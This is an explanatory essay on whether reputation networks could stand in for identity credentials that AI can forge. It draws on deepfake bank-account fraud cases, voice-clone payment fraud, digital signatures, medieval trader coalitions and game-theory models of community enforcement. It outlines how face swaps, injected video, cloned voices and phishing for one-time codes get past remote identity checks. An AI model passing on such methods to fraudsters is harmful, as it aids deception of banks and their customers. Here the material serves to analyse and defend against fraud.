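# Can reputation networks replace identity credentials that AI can forge?

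## What identity checks establish and which of them AI can defeat

Identity verification means checking that a person or organisation is who it claims to be. It usually happens once, when someone opens an account, rents a flat or starts a job. Authentication is a lighter check, made at each later contact, that the party logging in or calling is the same one as before. Both rely on credentials, which are anything shown to prove an identity or a right, such as a passport, a password, a familiar voice or a signed digital certificate. When the check is done remotely, most credentials reach the checker as a picture, a sound or a line of text, and AI programs can now produce convincing pictures, sounds and text of almost any person or document at very little cost.

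In villages and small trades, people have long trusted someone because others they trust have dealt with that person before. A reputation network is a group whose members share what they know of each other's conduct and treat one another accordingly. Software can now fake credentials such as a passport scan or a voice. Whether reputation networks could replace these credentials depends on what the credentials were used for, since "proving your identity" covers several different jobs.

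### Five questions

Someone who asks a stranger for proof of identity may want to know any of these things:

- Is this the same party as before? A bank needs to know this at every login. A forum where everybody writes under a pseudonym needs little else.
- Is this a human? Ticket sellers care about this, because programs can buy up a concert in seconds.
- Does this person have only one account? An online vote is worthless without some answer, even if nobody learns a single voter's name.
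- Which named person is it? Tax offices, courts and (by law) banks want this.
- Will this party behave well? Lenders, landlords and buyers mostly want this, and ask for a name because they cannot ask for it directly.

It is possible to know how someone is likely to behave without knowing who they are, and the reverse. Buyers may have decent grounds to expect good conduct from a pseudonymous seller because they know the same party has delivered reliably for ten years, even if they don't know the seller's name. A swindler's genuine passport establishes the swindler's name but gives buyers no grounds to expect good conduct.

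Here is what a checker learns from five common kinds of evidence, supposing that the evidence is genuine.

| Evidence | Same party? | Human? | One per person? | Named person? | Good conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport scan | No | No | Partly, if the checker refuses document numbers already on file | It names someone, who may not be the sender | No |
| Selfie video | Yes, against an earlier picture | Yes, if live | Partly, against every earlier face on file | Only next to a document | No |
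| Familiar voice | Yes | Yes, if live | No | Yes, for a listener who knows the speaker | Only what the listener remembers |
| Password | Yes, unless someone else has it | No | No | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, the same key | No | No | Only if someone has tied the key to a name | No |

The last column is nearly empty. A name is useful to a lender because it leads to a credit file, and to a court because it leads to an address. The main attraction of a reputation network is that it supplies information about conduct directly. But its members still have to attach what they know to a particular person, and when that person is on the phone, they first need to establish whether it is the same party as before.

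### A remote bank check, step by step

A bank that opens accounts through a phone app has to link an unknown phone user to a named person. The applicant first photographs a passport or identity card. Software reads the printed details, checks that they agree with one another and looks for traces of editing. A forger can submit a picture of a document that never existed, or of a real document with the name or photograph changed. Watermarks and raised print, which a border guard can inspect, are of little help because the bank receives only an image.

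Then the applicant takes a selfie, and the software compares the face with the one on the document. In a typical system a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, *f*(face), and the software accepts the pair if the distance between the two lists is below some threshold *t*:

‖*f*(selfie) − *f*(document photo)‖ < *t*

The bank cannot make the threshold *t* very small, because honest customers have ten-year-old passport photos, new beards and bad lighting. A forger's face swap, in which software lays one person's features over another's, therefore only has to fall within that threshold.

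Some banks finish with a liveness test, which tries to establish that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. The app may tell the applicant to turn their head, or it may analyse the video without giving any instructions. iProov (2026), a company that sells such tests, distinguishes three ways to get round them. An attacker can hold a photo, video or mask up to the camera, or replay a recording of somebody's earlier genuine session. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a prepared video into the software in place of the camera's output. Injection is the worst of these for the bank because it produces none of the signs of a screen held up to a lens, such as glare, flatness or a visible edge.

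A criminal case in Amsterdam shows the whole procedure failing. *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors told the district court a man had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The identity documents were real; some came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat and sent the supposed landlord a copy of their papers. The man submitted each document with a doctored image of his own face. The bank's verification system judged the manipulated photos correct, according to *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (Drimble, 2026), a local news item on the verdict that counts 47 accounts.

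Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by a firm that trains staff against scams, explains most clearly why the blended face passed. Matching a selfie to a document tests whether the two pictures are consistent, which these were, but not whether either shows a person who is there. Whether the man uploaded the selfies or injected them is not public. iProov, which sells liveness tests, blames the lack of a good one, and Brightside, which does not sell them, agrees that this was the weakness.

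The software never caught the man who defrauded ABN Amro with deepfakes. Bank staff noticed that one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, and the investigation that followed uncovered the rest of the fraud. In court he said that he had taken pictures of himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer and produced the images. The judges did not believe him. In June they sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank a little over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). The prison term was about double what prosecutors had asked for in March.

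Two other failures had little to do with face-swapping. ABN AMRO compared each selfie only with the document submitted with it, so it could not notice that several dozen customers were one man. The bank also mailed out a debit card for each account once it was open. Its authentication then worked as designed but protected the fraudster, because whoever held the card and PIN was the same party who had opened the account. According to Brightside, investigators tied the accounts to money laundering and to bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller posing as bank staff talks a victim into moving money.

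It is hard to know how common this is, because a man caught after one glaring mistake in nearly fifty attempts might have escaped notice if he had checked his pictures more carefully. In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people who, according to Brightside and iProov, had used the same trick with 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of their 44 applications succeeded, though that rate covers only one ring and one kind of check. Brightside also cites MIT Technology Review's reporting on roughly two dozen Telegram channels that sell stolen biometric data and the software to go with it, so the skill required is probably falling.

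The published statistics mostly come from companies with something to sell. iProov counted 1,151% more injection attacks on iPhones and iPads in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. That is about a 12.5-fold increase, which could mean a rise from 2 attacks to 25 or from 20,000 to 250,000. Identity-verification vendors put deepfakes at around one in five biometric fraud attempts, but Brightside, which sells training, warns that firms selling detection have a reason to overstate the threat. ABN AMRO's *Confidence in digital skills makes young adults vulnerable to online fraud* reports that 14% of the bank's clients aged 18 to 35 had suffered online fraud within a year. The bank published the survey to launch a safety campaign, and the figure covers all online fraud, with or without AI. The court cases are therefore better evidence that the method works, but nobody has good evidence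 of its scale.

The 2025 revision of the US federal digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, makes detecting injected video an objective for identity checks at the higher assurance levels, as Brightside and iProov both note. This will stop some attacks, but banks' software will have to keep telling real video from synthetic video as attackers improve the synthetic video.

### Voices and passwords

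Someone who recognises a caller by voice is authenticating them from memory. This worked while only a gifted mimic could imitate a person well enough to fool a colleague. Voice-cloning software can now do it with a recording of the target, and recordings exist of anyone who has given interviews or spoken at conferences.

In the largest recent case, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian lender Intesa Sanpaolo, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) cites a Court of Milan seizure decree that dates the message to 23 February 2026. The sender asked for urgent transfers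 from Fideuram's treasury on the pretext of rescuing a foreign deal (Forbes Italia, *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina*, 2026). The fraudsters then confirmed the instruction by phone, using a cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm.

Molesini told his finance department to pay, and the money went mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly. Authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped to recover roughly €53 million, but some €36 million disappeared through a chain of accounts into cryptocurrency. The sources' figures leave about €6 million unexplained. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. Reuters also reports that a year earlier, fraudsters mimicking an Italian minister's voice tricked the businessman Massimo Moratti out of nearly €1 million, which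 he later recovered.

On this account, nobody had to break into Fideuram's payment systems. The chairman himself gave the order to the finance department, so any check on his identity would have passed. The failure came earlier, when he relied on a name on a message and a voice on the phone to know who was asking. The call seemed to confirm the message, but both came from the fraudsters, who had chosen the channels.

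The case also bears on whether reputation can replace credentials. The bank chairman sent €95 million abroad because he trusted Messina and a lawyer who appeared to support the request, both of whom had excellent reputations. His opinion of the two men may have been sound, but it didn't protect him because he was dealing with neither of them. When a listener identifies people by voice alone, an impostor can exploit someone else's reputation, and the better that reputation is, the more useful it is to the impostor.

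In such cases, Brightside advises calling the supposed requester back on a number from one's own records. This works however good the clone is, because the check depends on who answers a line the real person has used before, rather than on how the caller sounds. It can still fail if a criminal has taken over the line.

A website checks a password by matching the typed string to the one on file, not by judging resemblance, so it lets in anybody who has the string. AI does not make a long random password noticeably easier to guess, but it helps with phishing, which means tricking people into typing their secrets into a false page or reading them out to a false official. A language model writes phishing messages in fluent Dutch or Italian, adapts them to each target, and can converse with thousands of people at once.

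One-time codes, which banks add so that a stolen password is not enough, are vulnerable to the same trick. The Dutch judgment *ECLI NL RBMNE 2023 6933* (Rechtspraak, 2023) concerns offences between August 2019 and August 2022 against customers of up to four banks. The counts include sending false links through online marketplaces and inducing people to hand over the genuine response codes that gave access to their accounts. *Rotterdam police arrest AI scammers over €400k thefts* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the arrest of a gang that ran a bogus bank helpdesk and persuaded customers to install an app that could read the chip on their bank card. The gang took nearly €400,000 from 170 people. Although the headline mentions AI, the same fraud would have been possible a decade ago with a phone call and a fake app. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, announced in October 2026 that financial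 fraud was moving from attacks on bank systems to the manipulation of customers, according to Drimble's *FICO* (2026). These cases fit that claim, though FICO has an interest in making it.

### What a digital signature changes

A digital signature is a mark on a message that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The holder's device generates the two keys together, keeps the secret one and gives out the public one. To sign a message *m*, the device computes *s* = Sign(secret key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If even one character of *m* changes after signing, the result is no.

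To log in this way, a customer registers a public key with the bank. At each visit the bank sends a new random number, the customer's phone signs it, and the bank verifies the signature. Recording past logins doesn't help an eavesdropper with the next one, because the number will be different. By contrast, somebody can use recorded phone calls and holiday photos to imitate a person's voice or face, and people can't stop producing this material.

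A digital signature check has no similarity threshold for a forgery to meet. An AI program can easily write a string that looks like a signature, but the checker runs a calculation and does not judge resemblance. A forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature as long as the mathematics behind the scheme holds and the software has no flaw. The claim that "AI defeats identity verification" is therefore true of document images, selfie matches with no liveness test and familiar voices on the phone. Whether it is true of liveness tests depends on the month and the vendor. It is false of signatures and of any other check whose strength lies in a secret that never leaves its owner's device.

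Criminals can still steal the device, plant software on it, or talk the owner into signing something. AI helps them persuade owners and, increasingly, break into devices. If Fideuram had required a signature on every payment order, Molesini would have signed. A signature on the request itself, made with a key that Molesini already knew to be Messina's, would have saved the money. Owners also lose their keys. A company that replaces a lost key after a selfie check or a phone call is again relying on evidence that can be imitated, and attackers will target that step first.

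A key also has no name attached at first. Somebody has to establish that it belongs to Carlo Messina, and the signature is only as reliable as that first check. States do this for passports, most of which now carry a chip with the holder's details and photograph, signed by the issuing state. A bank that reads the chip through the customer's phone can detect any alteration. A scan sent to a false landlord has no chip, so the Amsterdam method would have failed at the document check. A thief with the physical passport and a good face swap might still get through, because the state's signature authenticates the document but not the person holding it. Digital identity wallets, which keep state-signed documents on a phone, follow the same principle, as do personhood credentials, which certify that their holder is a real person and has only one such credential.

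Without an issuer of that kind, a signature proves very little. Anyone can generate a thousand keys, each in a fraction of a second, so a key is no evidence that its holder is human, let alone that each key belongs to a different person. An AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, can hold a key as easily as a person can. A signature does let other members of a network recognise a party they have dealt with before, whatever it looks or sounds like, and remember how it behaved.

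## How a community makes honesty pay without courts or documents

A merchant who cheats a customer usually loses that customer. If the customer's friends and trading partners also stop dealing with him, he loses far more, and he may decide in advance that cheating isn't worth it. Economists call this shared refusal to deal with a cheat "community enforcement." Their best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from Muslim North Africa, Sicily and Spain who traded across the Mediterranean by the eleventh century.

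Historians know these traders mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Jews there did not throw away paper that might carry the name of God. They left it in the storeroom, and a great many business letters ended up there. The historian Moshe Gil has published 818 letters and other documents, nearly all from the eleventh century.

### Agents a sea away

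A merchant in Fustat who wanted to sell pepper in Palermo could sail there with it or send it to a local trader to sell as his agent. The agent might then sell at a good price, report a lower one and keep the difference, and the merchant had no direct way of finding out.

In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by acting as what he called a coalition. Members employed other members as their agents, and no member would employ an agent who had cheated any of them. Members could also cheat a known cheat without being treated as cheats themselves, so an offender lost his protection as well as his work. The threat was effective because most members were both merchants and agents, so a dishonest agent usually had goods or money of his own in other members' hands. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif,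 2012) found that 71% of the traders who appear repeatedly in the letters worked in both roles, compared with 21% in twelfth-century Genoa.

About 15% of the content of the traders' letters concerns other traders' behaviour, more than any other subject except reports of transactions, according to a count Greif cites.

### The arithmetic of a good name

Suppose an honest agent earns *v* in every period, such as a sailing season, and could gain an extra *g* by cheating once. Income next season is worth a little less to him than income now, so he multiplies it by a discount factor *d*, which is below 1, and income two seasons away by *d*². If he cheats, the other members refuse to deal with him in each later season with probability *p*.

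An agent who stays honest can look forward to later income worth

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*)

A cheat keeps only a fraction 1 − *p* of this, on average. He gains *g* and loses the fraction *p*, so honesty pays if

*g* ≤ *d*·*p*·*v*/(1 − *d*)

With *v* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the later income is worth 90, and the largest temptation the agent will resist is 90*p*. The members need *p* to be at least 0.5 to deter him from stealing 45. They cannot deter a theft worth more than 90, even if every member hears of it and refuses him forever.

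If an agent works for twenty merchants in turn and only the victim reacts to a theft, then *p* is 1/20 and the limit is 4.5. If all twenty react, the limit is 90. A community can therefore entrust an agent with far more valuable cargo than any single merchant could, as long as news of a theft spreads, which becomes harder as the group grows.

The formula overestimates the limit when *p* is well below 1, because it assumes the agent steals once and is honest afterward. An agent whom half the members already refuse to hire may have little reason to be honest with the other half. If he steals every time somebody hires him and *p* stays at 0.5, the limit drops from 45 to about 8. More likely, *p* would rise with each new victim, which puts the real limit between those two figures.

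Greif explains why a merchant in Tunisia would turn away a capable agent for robbing somebody in Egypt by self-interest rather than loyalty. Suppose an agent with a clean record would lose 90 if he stole and everybody heard about it, while a known cheat, whom half the members already refuse to hire, has only 45 left to lose. A chance to steal 60 tempts the cheat but not the other man. The merchant would have to pay the cheat more to keep him honest, so he hires the other man.

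This works even if the cheat is by nature no more dishonest than anyone else, but only if another agent is easy to find and merchants expect one another to refuse cheats. If everyone expects only the victim to react, the cheat has nearly as much to lose by cheating as anybody else, so the Tunisian has no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks this was roughly the situation in Genoa, and that Genoese merchants relied more on courts as a result.

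### A judge without police

Keeping every trader informed about every other trader takes a lot of work. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) looked for an easier alternative in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. Their setting was the Champagne fairs, the great international markets of twelfth- and thirteenth-century France, where merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the goods later. A merchant could deliver rubbish and never come back.

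Milgrom and colleagues start with the case where everyone is perfectly informed. Two traders who are honest with each other earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the partner loses *b*. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Traders change partners every period and follow one rule: cheat a new partner if he broke the rule last period and you did not, and otherwise be honest.

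Breaking the rule brings an extra *a* − 1 today. It costs 1 + *b* next time, because the offender suffers a loss of *b* where he would have earned 1. Traders therefore stay honest if

*d*(1 + *b*) ≥ *a* − 1

The offender must also be willing to take his punishment by dealing honestly with somebody who is about to cheat him, so that he can return to good standing. He will do so if *d*(1 + *b*) ≥ *b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, both conditions hold whenever *d* is at least 0.5. It makes no difference who meets whom, so the system can work even if no two traders ever meet twice. But each trader needs to know how the stranger he meets behaved last time.

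In Milgrom and colleagues' model, a judge who keeps records supplies that knowledge. Before a deal, a merchant pays the judge a fee to ask whether the other party has left a judgment unpaid. If the deal goes wrong, the judge will hear a complaint only from a merchant who asked beforehand, and if he finds for the victim, he awards a sum. He cannot seize goods or arrest anybody, but he records any cheat who does not pay. The next merchant who asks about the cheat will find out and refuse to trade honestly with him, so paying the judgment costs the cheat less than losing the trade.

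Merchants pay the fee because only those who ask first have the right to complain later. Without that rule, they would be tempted to skip the fee and rely on everyone else's vigilance. The fees also support the judge when there are no disputes. The system works only if asking, giving evidence and holding hearings cost little compared with the frequency and profit of trade. A judge could also threaten to blacken an honest merchant's record unless the merchant pays him. The model can withstand some such threats, but it was not designed to cover every kind of extortion.

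The model has not held up well as a description of the Champagne fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Almendares's 2025 review, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, takes the theory seriously but also notes doubts that the "law merchant", the supposed body of private commercial law, ever existed as a legal code. The model is still good evidence that a record-keeper with no police could in principle make reputation work among strangers.

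### Did the Maghribis need courts?

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), the economist Jeremy Edwards and the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie had earlier reviewed the Maghribi letters and the secondary literature and concluded that the coalition never existed.

Their most damaging evidence concerned courts. The traders turned to Jewish courts, Muslim judges and the sultan. Gil, who knew the letters as well as anyone, thought that courts had drawn up a deed for practically every business partnership. Soldiers sometimes made a debtor pay. The traders also did business with Muslims, whom a boycott by Maghribi Jews would presumably have hurt less.

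Edwards and Ogilvie added that news was slow and often disputed. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. One merchant, Khalluf ben Musa, ignored gossip about his partner, telling him that "had I listened to what people say", they would never have gone into business together.

By the arithmetic above, slow news does limited harm. If a period is a year, and news reaches everybody a year late, the limit falls only from 90 to 81. False rumours do more harm, because they make members refuse honest agents too. If members refuse an honest agent with probability *q*, the agent gains less by staying honest, and the limit becomes 90(*p* − *q*). With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, the limit is 27 instead of 45. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that accusers sometimes had a motive to lie, since on Greif's account a cheat could be accepted back by compensating the victim.

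Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts, only that courts kept overseas agents honest. By his count, the sources his critics cite contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency. About three quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders handled each other's goods without pay. Jewish law gave a merchant little claim against an unpaid agent who did the job badly. Jewish courts also awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payment and had trouble reaching anyone who moved abroad. Greif finds that few associates were outsiders, with between six and ten Muslim agents and partners among more than 550.

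A low number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how well courts worked, as Greif himself says, because a useless court and a feared one might both have few cases. A low number of boycotts is ambiguous for the same reason. The argument therefore depends largely on a handful of individual disputes, two of which are worth examining closely.

In 1055 Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to a correspondent in Alexandria that his name was ruined. People said that he had taken a Maghribi gentleman's money. When he greeted somebody in the street, they answered that he owed money to the authorities. One person put the sum at 100 dinars, another at 500, and lately it had reached 1,000. Greif originally wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily cut their ties with Abun, but the full letter, which Edwards and Ogilvie printed, doesn't mention Sicily. The only person Abun says stopped answering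 him is Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Fustat, and the two were trading again within a few years. Edwards and Ogilvie also thought that the worst accusations came up in a court of law.

Greif answers that the word translated as "court" could mean any hall where people gathered, and that in another letter Abun complains that nobody in those lands will go into partnership with him. The critics seem to be right about Sicily, since Greif can show only that the correspondent came from there and probably wrote home. But on either side's reading, people who had lost nothing shunned Abun.

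The other quarrel dates from about 1040. A merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, in the Tunisian port of al-Mahdiyya, of withholding money owed to him. When a power of attorney for use against Yahya arrived from Egypt and became common knowledge, "the people became agitated and hostile to me", he wrote, and people who owed money to his late father stopped paying. Then a local judge examined the document, did not turn against Yahya and "stopped the affair". Edwards and Ogilvie see this as law at work, since a legal document began the trouble and a judge ended it. Greif sees it as reputation, since nobody sued Yahya in Tunisia over the power of attorney and the pressure came from other traders. The case looks most like the judge without police, since people learned from legal paperwork whom to distrust and did the punishing themselves.

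Neither courts nor gossip was reliable. In 1085 a trader in Alexandria gave a colleague power of attorney against a former partner who had avoided him for about ten years and sent no money or accounts. Legal action came late, and gossip had not made the partner pay in the meantime. Greif notes that the accused man had made a large profit with Byzantine traders, which may have been worth more to him than his Maghribi connections.

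The two sides ended up disagreeing less than their tone suggests. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), the published version of the critique, accepts that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements, but denies that it was exclusive or had clear edges. The Geniza historian Jessica Goldberg also concluded, in *Making Reputation Work* (2011), that the business community as a group helped with enforcement, though in a different role from the one Greif gave it. Her later book (2012) describes merchants using both gossip and legal tools. In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein reread more than 200 letters and proposed that the traders formed tight local clusters joined by a few well-connected people. News could then reach the merchants who needed it without reaching everyone,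 and trade could have continued with little or no help from public courts.

The letters suggest that *p* was well above what one victim could achieve alone and well below 1. Bystanders did punish people, but mostly within a few ports and sometimes on wrong information. The evidence does not show that the community managed entirely without courts, but it gives no sign that courts were the main reason agents stayed honest.

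### Knowing whom to punish

In both theories, members can already tell who is who. Greif defined his coalition as one in which agency relations exist only among people "with a specific identity". In the model of Milgrom and colleagues, each trader knows whom he is dealing with, and the judge's records would be useless if a cheat could return under another name.

For the Maghribis this was mostly true, because they knew one another by face, family and handwriting. When the agent Musa ben Hisda defended himself against an accusation, he reminded the merchant he worked for that "you know my lineage". Surnames often gave a family's home town. During his troubles, Abun signed a letter with the extra name al-Qabisi, which tied him to his birthplace in North Africa. Sons could inherit their fathers' standing and, in Yahya's case, a father's debts.

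When this informal knowledge was not enough, the traders went to court. Edwards and Ogilvie report, following Gil, that courts confirmed the identity and reliability of the people who drew up accounts. A merchant in Tunisia whose partner in Fustat had died took all the partner's letters to a court, had them certified and made three copies, to prove what the dead man owed him. However they punished cheating, the traders used official documents to establish who had written what.

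Reputation can therefore help predict whether a party will behave well only after something else has established that it is the same party as before. In the formula, *p* is the chance that a member has heard about the cheat multiplied by the chance that the member recognises him. If everybody has heard but only half would recognise him when he returned, the limit is 45 rather than 90. An impostor using somebody else's name, like the fraudsters who posed as Intesa Sanpaolo's chief executive, has no record of his own at stake, so for him *p* is zero and any theft is profitable.

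Forgery also helps cheats by letting them deny what they wrote. Abun could not deny his letters when his correspondent in Alexandria was showing them to other people. He objected bitterly, but he conceded several times that nobody in Jerusalem doubted the handwriting was his. If any stranger could have copied his handwriting, he could have called the letters forgeries.

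## What happens as the group grows: from word of mouth to written ratings

Greif counted a little over 550 agents and partners among the Maghribi traders, most of whom could reach somebody who knew the others with a letter or two. eBay has more than 100 million buyers. The value of a good reputation is calculated the same way at that size, but *p*, the chance that a cheat's next partner has heard of him and recognises him, can no longer depend on relatives writing to each other.

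### Strangers who punish everybody

In a hypothetical market, strangers are paired at random every day and learn nothing about each other, not even a name. The payoffs are the same as in the Champagne-fair model: two honest partners earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns *a* while the partner loses *b*, and two cheats earn nothing. Nobody can single out a cheat for punishment, because nobody would recognize him later.

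*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that members of such a community can still keep each other honest. Each member deals honestly until someone cheats him, then cheats everyone he meets. His victims do the same, and economists call this spread contagion. A trader who cheats once eventually suffers for it, because the cheating spreads until nearly everyone he meets is cheating too.

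The number of cheating members can at most double each day, so cheating needs at least about ten days to spread through a market of a thousand people and twenty to spread through a market of a million. A potential cheat in the larger market can expect more profitable days before the punishment arrives, so he has to care more about the future to stay honest. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that contagion can keep *N* members honest if (1 − *d*) × log *N* is small, where *d* is the discount factor. This condition is mild, because going from a thousand members to a million only doubles log *N*.

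Contagion is fragile. Kandori conceded that under contagion "innocent players will necessarily be punished" and that a little noise can bring down the whole community (quoted in Sugaya and Wolitzky, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, 2020). He suspected that this is why we seldom see it. In 1994 Glenn Ellison found a version that survives occasional slips, but he pointed out that it would collapse if even one member were "crazy" and always cheated.

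### A few members who always cheat

In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a much stronger result than Ellison's remark. If a large group is anonymous and contains an uncertain number of members who always cheat, no strategy keeps the others honest, however patient they are.

Suppose an ordinary member is deciding whether to start cheating every day. If she did, the market would look to everyone else as if it had one more bad member. People who know only roughly how many bad members there are can't tell the difference, so they can't punish her for cheating. She cheats, and so does every other ordinary member, for the same reason.

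In their working version, Sugaya and Wolitzky put a ceiling on what an ordinary member can earn per meeting, on a scale where 1 means that everyone is always honest and 0 that everyone always cheats:

average gain ≤ Δ × *a* / min(*a* − 1, *b*)

Here Δ is the distance between two probability distributions, that of the number of bad members and the same distribution moved up by one. It is close to 1 if one extra cheat would be obvious and close to 0 if nobody would notice. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the values used for the fairs, the ceiling is 2Δ. If each member of a very large market is bad independently of the others, it works out like this:

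| Average number of bad members | Δ | Ceiling on average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The size of the market hardly matters. A hundred people who always cheat, in a market of a million, are enough to wipe out nearly all the gains from honest trade. The damage comes from not knowing how many cheats there are. If everybody knew that exactly a thousand members always cheated, Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient traders could still cooperate, because one more cheat would stand out.

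The assumption that some members never respond to incentives fits fake online accounts rather well, though it may seem odd for a village. Someone who can open accounts at almost no cost has no reason to protect the future of any one of them, so the profitable way to use them is to cheat every time. He can also run five accounts this week and five hundred next week, which makes the number of bad members unpredictable as well as large. AI programs that can hold a conversation lower his costs further. However, the theorem assumes that members meet each other with roughly equal probability, so people who mostly deal with old acquaintances are safer than the theorem implies.

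One remedy is to stay small. If one person in fifty is bad and every extra member adds the same gains from trade, the best size for an anonymous group that relies on contagion is about fifty. Even a group that size has only a 36% chance of having no bad members.

Names are a better remedy, because members can punish the cheat and leave everyone else alone. If two people meet often, either can punish a betrayal by no longer dealing honestly with the other. But in a market of a thousand people where each has one meeting a day, a given pair meets about once in three years, so others have to punish on the victim's behalf. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such punishment fails if the members never talk. A member then learns from each meeting only whether one person cheated, so learning enough about *N* people takes on the order of *N* meetings.

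If members do talk, the group can tolerate bad members. Each member keeps a blacklist of people who have cheated an honest member, shares it at every meeting and refuses to deal honestly with anybody on it. The lists spread about as fast as contagion does, so the group again needs only (1 − *d*) × log *N* to be small. (Simple blacklists can unravel in the unlikely event that a large share of the members are bad, so the exact proof uses more complicated strategies.) The messages have to cover the reputations of a sizeable share of the membership, so a large market needs something closer to a database than to a chat. Being able to identify members isn't always enough, though. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, found that voluntary contributions to a public good still fail in large populations where some people never contribute, even if others can direct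 rewards to individuals.

Gossip also has to be true and reach other traders. Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, studied when traders will truthfully report who cheated. If both sides of a deal could profit by cheating, traders will report truthfully only at low volumes of trade. If only one side could, the need for honest reports puts no limit on the volume. Online shops have this safer arrangement because the buyer pays first, so only the seller can cheat.

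*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) studies people who see and talk only to their neighbours in a network. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than acting alone, provided that the network is "2-connected", which means that removing any one person never cuts the rest in two. This general guarantee fails in other networks because a lone go-between could suppress or distort the news. If Bernstein is right that the Maghribis formed tight clusters joined by a few well-connected people, the spread of reliable news depended heavily on having more than one such person between any two clusters.

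### Distance, law and prison gangs

In most of these models, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) instead places traders around a circle, where distance can be geographic, economic or social. Distant partners offer larger gains, but people meet their neighbours more often, and news of cheating travels mostly between neighbours.

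A trader who cheats somebody nearby will soon meet people who have heard about it. If he cheats somebody on the far side of the circle, he has more to gain, and the news spreads among people he will rarely meet. Traders therefore stay honest without outside enforcement only when they are close enough to each other. In a small world, everyone is close enough. Once the world grows past a certain size, the distance over which trade stays honest is likely to shrink, presumably because each trader meets more people who are too far away to hear how he has behaved.

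Outside enforcement, such as a court system, costs money and is worthwhile only if the world is large enough. Some worlds may be too big for gossip and too small to support a court, and Dixit notes that a large world with courts is not necessarily better off than a small community without them. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* argues that groups switch to a legal system because monitoring gets more expensive with each new member, while a legal system is expensive to set up but eventually becomes cheaper.

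*Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, a dissenting paper on trade between groups in precolonial Africa, accepts that group punishment breaks down among large numbers of dissimilar people, but argues that strangers can reduce the social distance between them by sending signals beforehand. This would work only as long as the signals are harder for a swindler to produce than for an honest trader.

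California's prisons provide a historical test, because prisoners can't leave and can't sue over a drug debt. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek describes how the prisons had no gangs for about a century. Prisoners followed an unwritten convict code (pay your debts, don't inform), and anyone who broke it got a bad name among men he would keep meeting. The first major gang, the Mexican Mafia, formed in 1957. Over the following decades the prison population grew greatly, passing 170,000 in 2006, and became more mixed. Nobody could keep track of so many strangers moving between prisons.

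In Skarbek's account, gangs solved this by making groups answer for individuals. A new arrival aligns himself with a group, usually of his own race. If he doesn't pay for his drugs, his own group makes him pay or beats him, because otherwise the creditor's group would hold all of them responsible. A dealer then needs to know only the reputation of the customer's group, and there are only a handful of groups. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) shows that a similar arrangement can work in theory. Patient strangers can cooperate even if nobody can verify their names, provided that they hold a cheat's whole community responsible.

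The groups still have to know whom they are letting in, so they check documents. Gangs demand a newcomer's "paperwork", the court or prison records that show what crime put him there and whether he has informed on anyone. Some also give newcomers questionnaires and circulate written lists of people in bad standing, much like the blacklists in the theory. So even people with strong reasons to avoid the state rely on its records to find out who a stranger is.

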